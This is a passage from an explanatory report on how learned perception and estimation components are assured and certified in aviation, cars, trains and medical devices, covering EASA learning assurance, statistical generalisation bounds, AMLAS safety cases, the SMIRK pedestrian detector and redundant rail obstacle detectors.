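Goodloe finds the idea reasonable but incomplete, because an examination is only part of how people qualify. Many licences have a minimum age, and some require years of apprenticeship, during which mentors remove candidates who cannot cope in a crisis. Researchers cannot reproduce this experience for a machine because they do not understand well enough what it contributes.

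A driving test can be short because the examiner knows roughly how people generalise. Somebody who notices ten pedestrians will almost certainly notice one in an unusual hat. Nobody can assume that a network will generalise in the same way. The classifier that Luettig and colleagues trained on LEDs, for example, was often completely confident when it misidentified a motor. The comparison does weaken Goodloe's first step, because society sometimes accepts safety-critical performance without a specification. But society does so where people have long experience of how the candidates behave in new situations, and where it tolerates more accidents than the limits for aircraft systems allow.

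### Deriving the operating conditions from data

In Burton and Herd's contract, a specification has two parts, the assumptions and the guarantees. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the first part automatically. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, treats each recorded situation as a point and gives its surroundings a score that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. It combines the scores from all the points:

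*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α₁*(*x*)) × (1 − *α₂*(*x*)) × …

If two recorded points give a new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the operational design domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Engineers can also supply situations that must stay outside the domain, and the method then narrows the influence of nearby points until those situations fall outside.

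Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of a prototype collision-avoidance system, whose correct domains they already knew, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Over 99% of the test situations that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at the threshold chosen by their calibration procedure, it recognised only 59% of the situations that belonged in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

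Missing valid conditions is the safer kind of mistake, but it would make a system refuse to operate in many places where it should work. The method also finds where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues warn that a dangerous condition in the recordings will remain inside the domain unless somebody excludes it. The result also covers only the assumptions, so even a perfect description of when a pedestrian detector may operate would leave open what it must detect.

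### Specifying the system instead of the component

A car's designers can define a collision even though they may be unable to define a pedestrian in pixels. For this reason, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for specifying and checking the whole system. Requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and the distances between them. Zheng and colleagues want perception networks to pass on an explicit description of the scene, including what is uncertain or unknown, so that conventional tools can check what the rest of the system does with it. Goodloe also accepts that engineers can sometimes specify safe operation when they cannot specify the learned component.

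Engineers can then work backwards to a requirement for the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which give the range of outputs a network may produce in each real situation. Suppose a car is half a metre left of the lane's centre. The contract might allow the network to report anything from 0.3 to 0.7 metres, if engineers can show that the car stays in its lane whichever of those values the controller receives. Researchers have used data to build such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing.

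This is the best answer to Goodloe's second step, because it produces a checkable requirement without defining a lane in pixels. It works well where an instrument can measure the true value, such as the car's position. Engineers still have to show that the network stays within the range for images nobody has recorded, so the size of the state space and the network's opacity become obstacles again. For a pedestrian detector, they could work out how many frames in a row the car can safely miss somebody, but a person would still have to look at each frame to decide whether it contains a pedestrian.

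## Learning assurance, the approach proposed in aviation

Developers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, and for perception tasks they often have no complete specification to check the network against. But they control the data, the training and how they measure performance. EASA proposes to accept evidence about these instead, an approach it calls learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes the definition, which requires the applicant to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the component performs as required, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

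DO-178C also relies on evidence about how developers built the software, which Rushby justifies by the chance that the software is perfect. That justification does not apply to a camera's neural network that gets 1% of its test pictures wrong, because the network is known to be imperfect. Development records do not reduce the error rate, but they can give an assessor grounds for believing the 1% figure, by showing that the test pictures resemble what the camera will see and were not used to train the network.

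According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA wrote in 2021 that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data would carry over to unseen operational data. This challenge concerns the number of possible situations more than unreadable weights, for which EASA has separate explainability objectives.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side climbs back up through tests. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, published a version with a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima and colleagues then worked through the steps that the first report had left open. Applied to a runway detector, the process looks like this:

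| Step | What the developer does | What the step replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | States the accuracy needed and the operational design domain | Nothing |
| Data management | Collects and labels pictures, and divides them into training, validation and test sets | Analysis of the design: the pictures stand in for low-level requirements |
| Learning process management | Chooses candidate networks, measures of success and training software | Analysis of the design: an assessor reviews these choices instead of the weights |
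| Model training | Trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set and keeps the best | Writing the code |
| Learning process verification | Runs the chosen network on the test set, estimates its performance on new pictures and studies its failures | Test coverage |
| Model implementation | Translates the network for the aircraft's computer | Nothing |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks that the installed version is fast enough and still accurate | Nothing |
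| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data were complete, representative and correctly used | Test coverage |
| Requirements verification | Tests the whole system | Nothing |

Neither kind of replacement is exact. A reviewer who examines the data may notice that it has no pictures of fog, but will not find out what the network learned from the pictures it does have. Structural coverage can expose code that no requirement called for, whereas a representative test set can expose unrequested behaviour only if it includes a situation that triggers it.

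EASA developed these steps into objectives in its concept papers of 2021 and 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, applicants must define and check the quality of their data, quantify how well the network generalises, and show that converting it to run on the aircraft does not degrade it. They must also document the whole process, so that an investigator could trace the installed version back to the training run and data that produced it. This traceability would help after an accident, but it links the weights to a data set, whereas DO-178C links each line of code to a reason for having it.

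### What a test set can prove

A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on the data used to measure it. The most useful kind relies on pictures that the developer held back from training. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a standard formula. If a network's true error rate is *R*, and its measured rate on *n* independent pictures is *r*, then

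chance that *R* and *r* differ by more than *ε* ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. With 100,000 pictures, this gives

*ε* = √(ln 40 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points. If the network gets 1% of the pictures wrong, its true error rate very probably lies between 0.57% and 1.43%. The formula contains neither the number of possible inputs nor the number of weights, so it works for a completely opaque component with an input space of any size.

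The margin is valid only if the pictures are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service. Video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, 100,000 frames are less than three hours of video. If the view changes noticeably only every ten seconds, the recording contains about 1,000 different scenes, and the margin grows to about 4.3 points.

The formula also assumes that the developer chose the network before looking at the test results. A developer who tries 1,000 networks on the same pictures and submits the best one may have picked a network that scored well by luck. Allowing for this changes the ln 40 in the formula to ln(40 × 1,000) and raises the margin from 0.43 to 0.73 points. Cima and colleagues warn that, for this reason, repeated use of a test set needs careful control.

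Classical generalisation bounds apply the same allowance to the training data themselves. Training selects one network from all those that the weights could have formed, so the bound has to allow for every one of them. A collision-avoidance network for ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2^416,000 possible networks:

| Networks the developer could have selected | Margin with 100,000 examples |
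|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.43 points |
| 1,000 | 0.73 points |
| 2^416,000 | 120 points |

The last row is true but uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 1.4 billion examples. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, it would take about 15 trillion.

The classical bound is so loose because it has to cover the worst network that training could have produced, including one that memorised its examples. A large network can learn all its training labels even when they have been shuffled among the pictures, and it then does no better than guessing on new pictures. Networks trained on correct labels usually generalise far better than the classical bounds guarantee, but there is no agreed theory for predicting how much better. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on held-out data.

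### From an error rate to a safety target

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer caused a major failure, for which the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, the network could be wrong on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its images. The margin of 0.43 percentage points is about 15 million times that fraction.

The formula gives a looser limit than necessary when errors are rare, so this comparison is somewhat unfair. If a network makes no mistakes on 100,000 pictures, a better calculation puts an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on its error rate, which is still around 100,000 times too high. Meeting the target would take about 11 billion independent pictures without a mistake. At ten pictures a second, that would take 300,000 hours, the same failure-free test time that any other component would need.

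An error on one image seldom causes a failure, because the system combines many images before it acts. Pai shows how to derive a requirement for the network from a safety target. DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate, but Pai expects authorities to want both a failure rate and an assurance level for learned components.

The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign, adapted from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. It follows these steps:

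1. **Severity.** The pilots are also looking out for signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **The network's share.** The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. It assumes two signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each.
3. **Time available.** The system must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away, at a speed of up to 30 knots. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images.
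4. **Confirmation rule.** The system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails only if the network misses the sign seven times or more.
5. **Requirement for the network.** If each miss has probability *p* and misses are independent, the chance of at least seven is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. It equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some room.

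In theory, a network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten is therefore good enough. At that rate, the system would overlook about one sign in 20,000. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent pictures would be enough to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. That margin is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124.

The same formula gives a miss rate of about 6% for a safety target a hundred times stricter. Such a large gain in safety from such a small improvement in the network is suspicious, and it results from assuming that misses in different pictures are independent. Suppose a network finds nearly every sign in every picture, but one sign in 1,000 is so dirty or badly lit that the network misses it in all 12. Its miss rate per picture is only 0.1%, a hundred times better than the requirement, but it still overlooks one sign in 1,000, which is five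 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, and assumes independence only to derive the requirements, not to verify them. Developers would also have to test the complete component on real sequences of images. By the usual calculation for failure-free tests, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss, which is plausible for a determined company. The stricter target would require 1.5 million. Combining images therefore narrows the gap a great deal if the errors are scattered, but hardly at all if they come from situations that the network always gets wrong.

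Pai also corrects parts of the earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 and required five detections out of 12. With those values, the formula above gives about four missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit. Pai's analysis is incomplete, though, because it leaves false alarms for later work.

### Runway signs and the weight of a helicopter

Dmitriev and colleagues also tried to fit a runway-sign classifier into the existing standards. They began with Level D, then aimed for Level C by adding a second, dissimilar network, so that a mistake by one would not be enough to cause a failure. But both networks may fail on the same input, such as a dirty sign. Butler and Finelli identified this weakness in separately written programs.

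A more detailed example comes from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA. Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight, so operators add up the weights of the airframe, crew, fuel and load, and err on the heavy side. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates take-off weight from 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second over 25 steps. The team assumed Level C and followed the W-shaped process.

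No formula connects these measurements to the weight, so the team could not specify the right output for a given input. It wrote statistical requirements instead:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
| Upper end of the 99% confidence interval for that error | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the network explains | above 80% | 84.9% |
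| Lower end of the 99% confidence interval for that share | above 76% | above 82.8% |
| Number of test samples | above 1,811 | 2,110 |

The results are well within the limits, and the team needed only about 2,000 samples because estimating an average takes far fewer samples than estimating how often a rare failure occurs. But the weight estimate may feed a system that warns pilots about terrain, where one very bad estimate could matter more than the average. The network's output always stays between the helicopter's empty and maximum weights. Within that range, none of these requirements limits how wrong a single estimate can be.

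The team also made the network easier to analyse by replacing functions whose outputs could grow without limit with functions whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. A verification tool could then prove, using interval bounds, that no intermediate result would overflow on the aircraft's processor. The proof does not show whether the network's estimates are right.

In 2025 members of the same team had proposed a margin for differences between the trained network and the installed one, because matching them to the last bit is hard. This time they required an exact match, and got one on the test data in eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. In the ninth, the processor did a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which rounds differently. Changing a compiler setting fixed the mismatch.

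Both examples are research demonstrations, not approvals. EASA also managed the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project, part of the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. The project studied how to show that models generalise and are robust, and that data are complete and representative. These are the parts of learning assurance that stand in for test coverage. The project published its final report in May 2024 and, according to EASA, recommended a general development procedure for putting the W-shaped process into practice. It also aimed to ease the remaining limits on machine learning in safety-critical uses, but the draft industry standard still contained the main limit a year later.

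### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels according to how work is divided between the system and people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are easy to confuse with assurance levels, which describe how bad a failure would be.

| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
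|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General rules for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had still to respond in September |
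| EASA's second proposal | Applies the general rules to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised, non-adaptive models up to assurance Level C | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

EASA's Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, states that it is not definitive guidance. EASA can still refer to it in an individual certification project, so it is the closest thing European applicants have to a rule book. EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The terms of reference for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. The second proposal was due to follow in 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, 2025), and in September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described it as a future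 step.

The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) calls the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, adds reinforcement learning. This matters because much of the W-shaped process deals with labelled examples, whereas reinforcement-learning systems learn by trial and error without them. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation authority, has consulted on a special condition for learned systems because it considers that its existing rules for small aeroplanes do not cover them adequately.

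The FAA has chosen to start with individual projects and develop general standards later. An applicant proposes a use, then agrees with the FAA on suitable evidence in a document called an issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to keep existing methods wherever they work, begin with low-criticality functions and approve only models that stop learning before deployment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report the FAA published in June, goes further and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

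The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing since they published their statement of concerns. It thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to specify and measure for each system:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data;
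- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

This objection has some force, because a careful process cannot make a network perfect. But the alternative relies even more on the data. The FAA's list treats unintended behaviour as whatever the model does outside its operational design domain, so a wrong answer inside the domain counts as part of the expected error. How reliable that error rate is depends on the sample used to estimate it.

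The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, now with a target of the end of December 2026. Reports on reinforcement learning and on example applications are due in mid-2027.

### Why the draft stops at Level C

Draft 7 of ED-324 excludes any component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, since those require Levels B and A. SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit guards against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels. Neither explanation includes a specific obstacle to certification, but the level at which the limit is set is some evidence about which obstacle matters.

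A missing specification is the least likely reason for the limit, because the limit applies to every learned component, including networks that imitate an existing algorithm and so have an exact specification.

Opacity alone does not explain why the committee stopped at Level C either, because a network's weights are as hard to read at Level D as at Level A. DO-178C calls for low-level requirements from Level C upwards, and a network cannot provide them. If that had been the reason, the committee would more naturally have stopped at Level D. Levels B and A do add stricter structural coverage, for which the W-shaped process has no real equivalent.

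The targets for failure rates fit the limit better. Testing a thousand copies of a component could demonstrate the Level C target in weeks, but the Level B target would take years. The draft's limit is therefore at about the point where testing becomes impractical. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as based on performance, with safety depending on thresholds and accepted error. Such an approach can cover only the levels of performance that can be measured.

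Conventional software also has too many states to test and a target too strict to demonstrate by testing, yet authorities approve it at Level A because people can analyse it. The limit is therefore probably at Level C because tests cannot supply enough evidence above that level and opacity prevents the analysis that would supply the rest. The size of the state space contributes less directly, by making it hard to show that the data are representative. This is an inference from where the limit falls, and the committee may simply have wanted experience with less dangerous functions first.

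### Whether any learned component has been approved

In the United States, the furthest documented progress is on a cockpit function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function is Level D because the pilots can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, the data and the training. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards.

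This agreement about what evidence will be enough is an important step, but it is not approval to install the equipment. Kyle Ford of Collins said at a conference in October 2025 that the work with the FAA had taken more than a year. According to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, Ford explained that the company wanted to test the certification path rather than create a new capability. The chosen function suits that purpose because the network imitates an existing algorithm, so the engineers know the right answers, and because a wrong answer has no serious consequences.

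Predictions of a first approval have been optimistic. Warwick (2024) reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected to certify PilotEye, a camera-based system for spotting other objects, by early 2025. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow a first certification in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first European approvals by the end of that year. None of these accounts describes a completed approval. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific a summary of its AI work that listed the concept papers, the proposed rules and MLEAP, but no approved system.

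## Safety cases for learned components in cars, trains and medical devices

Aviation's draft standard gives developers of learned components a new list of objectives to meet. Developers of cars and trains more often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards for nuclear power, air-traffic control and medical devices already call for one, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

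With a fixed list, an assessor mainly checks whether the developer did everything on it. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often doesn't explain why that is enough. In a safety case, the developer must write this reasoning down. The case starts from a broad claim, such as "the network finds stop signs reliably enough on British roads", and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on a test report or some other evidence. It also states its assumptions. An assessor can then dispute the evidence, reject an assumption, or accept both but deny that they support the claim. For example, the assessor might accept that a network found 99% of the signs in its test pictures but object that the pictures came from Germany.

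Safety cases suit learned components because there is no agreed list of methods sufficient to show that these components are safe. But there is also no rule for deciding when an argument is good enough, so two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same case.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York published a method for writing such cases in 2021. Its name, AMLAS, stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and each of its six stages contributes one part of the argument:

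| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in a stated environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The targets for the model capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing | Checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
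| 4. Learning | The developers built the model suitably, and it meets its targets on their own test data | Test results; a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data that played no part in development | Independent tests; formal proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the safety requirements once installed | Integration tests; plans for monitoring it in service |

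Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs in camera images. In stage 1 they require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten frames a second, the 1% limit would allow a false detection about every ten seconds, so the safety case also depends on the software that combines the frames.

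Stage 2 combines the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. A network could make up for missed signs by doing better on the rest, so the developer has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees each of the original limits. Paterson and colleagues list the precise definition of such measures as an open question for the method. The lack of a specification is still a problem, but the developer at least has to defend a particular number.

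The size of the state space becomes a problem in stage 3. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The developer should have pictures of every combination that can occur, and each combination still covers countless different scenes.

The verification data in stage 5 should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than the system will meet in normal use. This is a good way to find faults, but a test set with extra fog and half-hidden signs cannot give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in ordinary driving. A developer who needs that estimate has to collect a second, representative sample.

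No stage of AMLAS requires anyone to understand the weights. The stage 4 log records why the developers chose a type of network and its settings, but not why the trained network gives a particular answer. An assessor who thinks that opacity rules out approval would have to dispute the claim that the stage 5 tests are sufficient.

### A complete case: SMIRK

SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. It came out of SMILE, the Swedish project that also surveyed practitioners about size and opacity. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK's pedestrian detector and published the code, data and full safety argument.

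When the system's radar detects an object that the car will reach in under four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network filters out unfamiliar objects, in the same way as Luettig and colleagues' filter for LEDs. The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian.

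The operational design domain is tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each. They trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for their own tests and kept three for independent verification: a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child. With the filter on, the verification results were:

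| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of pictures within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of pictures within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | at most 1% | 2.3% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

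Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector met all its requirements, but the fourth result fails the requirement as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the team checked the result against a limit of 3%. Without the filter, only 0.13% of sequences had two or more misses. Outsiders can find this discrepancy because the safety case is public, which is a good argument for publishing safety cases.

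The results for each figure reveal where the extra misses come from:

| Pedestrian | Pictures | Misses by the detector alone | Misses with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Any figure touching the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

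In nearly all the misses of the child, the child was more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. The results for the construction worker are more worrying, because the detector almost always found him but the filter then rejected more than 2,500 of the detections. His clothes are a plausible reason, since none of the three training figures was a construction worker. Once the filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single bad frame could stop the car from braking at all. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers figures at the edge of the picture, distant children and the filter's unreliability at close range, but not this problem.

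The team also tested the whole system. They reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but hit the pedestrian in two because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked in another 13 scenarios, which had cubes, cones and other simple shapes in the road.

**Gaps in the specification.** The team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that SMIRK could meet it, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. They also had no general description of what is not a pedestrian, so they had to use simple shapes to represent all other objects, such as dogs, bins and road signs. Even a correct detection was hard to define. The team counted one only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of their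 combined area. A detected pedestrian whose box overlapped less than that counted as a false alarm, although braking would have been the right response.

Some gaps in the safety case come from the size of the state space. The 202,712 verification pictures of pedestrians show only three people, so they are good evidence of how the component handles those three figures at many distances and angles, but weak evidence of how it would handle anyone else. The case already takes 34 separate documents and data sets to cover one pedestrian on an empty road, and real roads would add other people, traffic, weather and clutter.

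The filter is opaque, so nobody can tell from its weights why it rejected the construction worker or who else it would reject. More training pictures of people in work clothes would probably fix this fault but would not reveal others. The team relied on tests because they considered formal proof too immature for a network this complex.

### Whether an obstacle detector for trains can reach SIL 3

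Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where unexpected obstacles are not a concern. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that authorities could already certify driverless freight trains on open lines at up to 120 km/h. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible because nobody has shown that obstacle detection is reliable enough at higher speeds.

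The design uses machine learning only for perception. Conventional software, which existing rail standards cover, decides when to brake. The detector must not wrongly report a clear track more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is the target for SIL 3. The stated justification for choosing SIL 3 is that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

The number of possible obstacles is unlimited, so the team sorts images into equivalence classes, which are groups that one test could represent. Two pictures that the network labels "obstacle" belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without passing through a picture that the network labels "no obstacle"; otherwise, they belong to different classes. These classes come from the mathematics of the trained network, so they avoid the usual assumption that a network groups pictures as people do.

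*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes how to test with these classes. The tester draws random obstacle pictures until every class has appeared at least once. With ten equally common classes, this takes about 29 pictures on average. The tester then assumes there is one more class, containing obstacles the network misses, and keeps drawing until a picture from that class would very probably have appeared. If none has, the tester concludes that the known classes are complete.

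The method gives some assurance that the tests have reached every region of images that the network classifies as an obstacle. But the dangerous images lie outside all these regions, and the classes do not make them easier to find. If a hidden group of these images makes up one in a million obstacle images, the tester needs about three million images for a 95% chance of seeing one from the group. Gleirscher and colleagues reject simple random sampling because small error rates require too many images, yet their own search for a hidden group needs at least as many.

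**Combining the detectors.** A single network is not nearly reliable enough, so each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either sees an obstacle, the module reports one. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. For a dangerous failure, all six channels have to miss the same obstacle. The calculation is short:

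1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. This is an assumed value, based on published results that suggest current systems do no better than 2%.
2. If the two channels in a module fail independently, both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the image, twice in 24 hours, or 1/12 times per hour. One module would therefore fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵, which roughly fits one obstacle a day instead of two.)
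4. If the three modules also fail independently, all of them miss 0.0016³, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, of obstacles.
5. Dividing by 12 gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, nearly 300 times better than the target.

### How much depends on independence

Six individually mediocre detectors achieve this result only if their errors are independent. As with the runway signs, a few cases that are always missed would invalidate it. If all six detectors miss the same one obstacle in 1,000, the system fails at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, over 800 times the target. To meet the target, they must all miss the same obstacle in fewer than about one case in 830,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, this is 30 million hours of operation, the same as for testing any other component against a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

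Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical check instead. For each test picture, they would find the pixels that mattered most to each channel, then use a chi-squared test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The researchers infer that channels that base their answers on different features will also make mistakes independently.

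This inference is weak because the channels could use different pixels and still fail together. For example, the wheels and the grille are both hard to see in the dark. Two good detectors may also fail the check because both use the pixels that show the obstacle. A test that finds no association in a few thousand pictures cannot rule out a shared weakness that affects one obstacle in a million.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the rail standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, which do not include a network's mistakes. They would therefore rely on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, for this part of the approval. They show that the target is achievable if the errors are independent, but they do not establish that independence.

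### What a train should have to achieve

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, review several analyses of what the safety target should be and find that they partly disagree. One set of proposals ranges from SIL 1 to SIL 3, depending on the function. The German project safe.trAIn accepts a detector that fails 1% of the times it is needed. With two obstacles a day, that would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, over 8,000 times the rate that Peleska and colleagues allow.

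Human drivers are an obvious but difficult standard of comparison. The simple assumption that drivers make one error per 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets for a machine. But a study of accidents found that even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, because they see the obstacle too late to stop. If authorities accepted that figure as the baseline, a detector that missed many obstacles might still be an improvement.

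Too many false alarms would also be a problem. Peleska and colleagues treat them as an availability issue, while Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among typical safety goals. In the six-channel design, any one channel can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, the train would brake needlessly about 6% of the time.

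Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the network's operational design domain into many small "micro" domains, each with its own required behaviour, training data and tests. One domain might cover a person on a level crossing in daylight. Engineers could then use explainability methods to identify which parts of the network handle each domain, which would restore some traceability. Thomas and Conrad see no comparable remedy for structural coverage. They expect these measures to achieve only a low level of safety integrity for the network alone, so the surrounding system has to provide the rest of the required integrity.

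### What the newer standards ask for

Several documents now fill the gaps that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262. One is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which covers AI in road vehicles. Besides faults, it requires carmakers to consider what Thomas and Conrad call "output insufficiencies", cases where an AI component's output is not good enough although nothing has broken. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data, test it, monitor it in service and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard.

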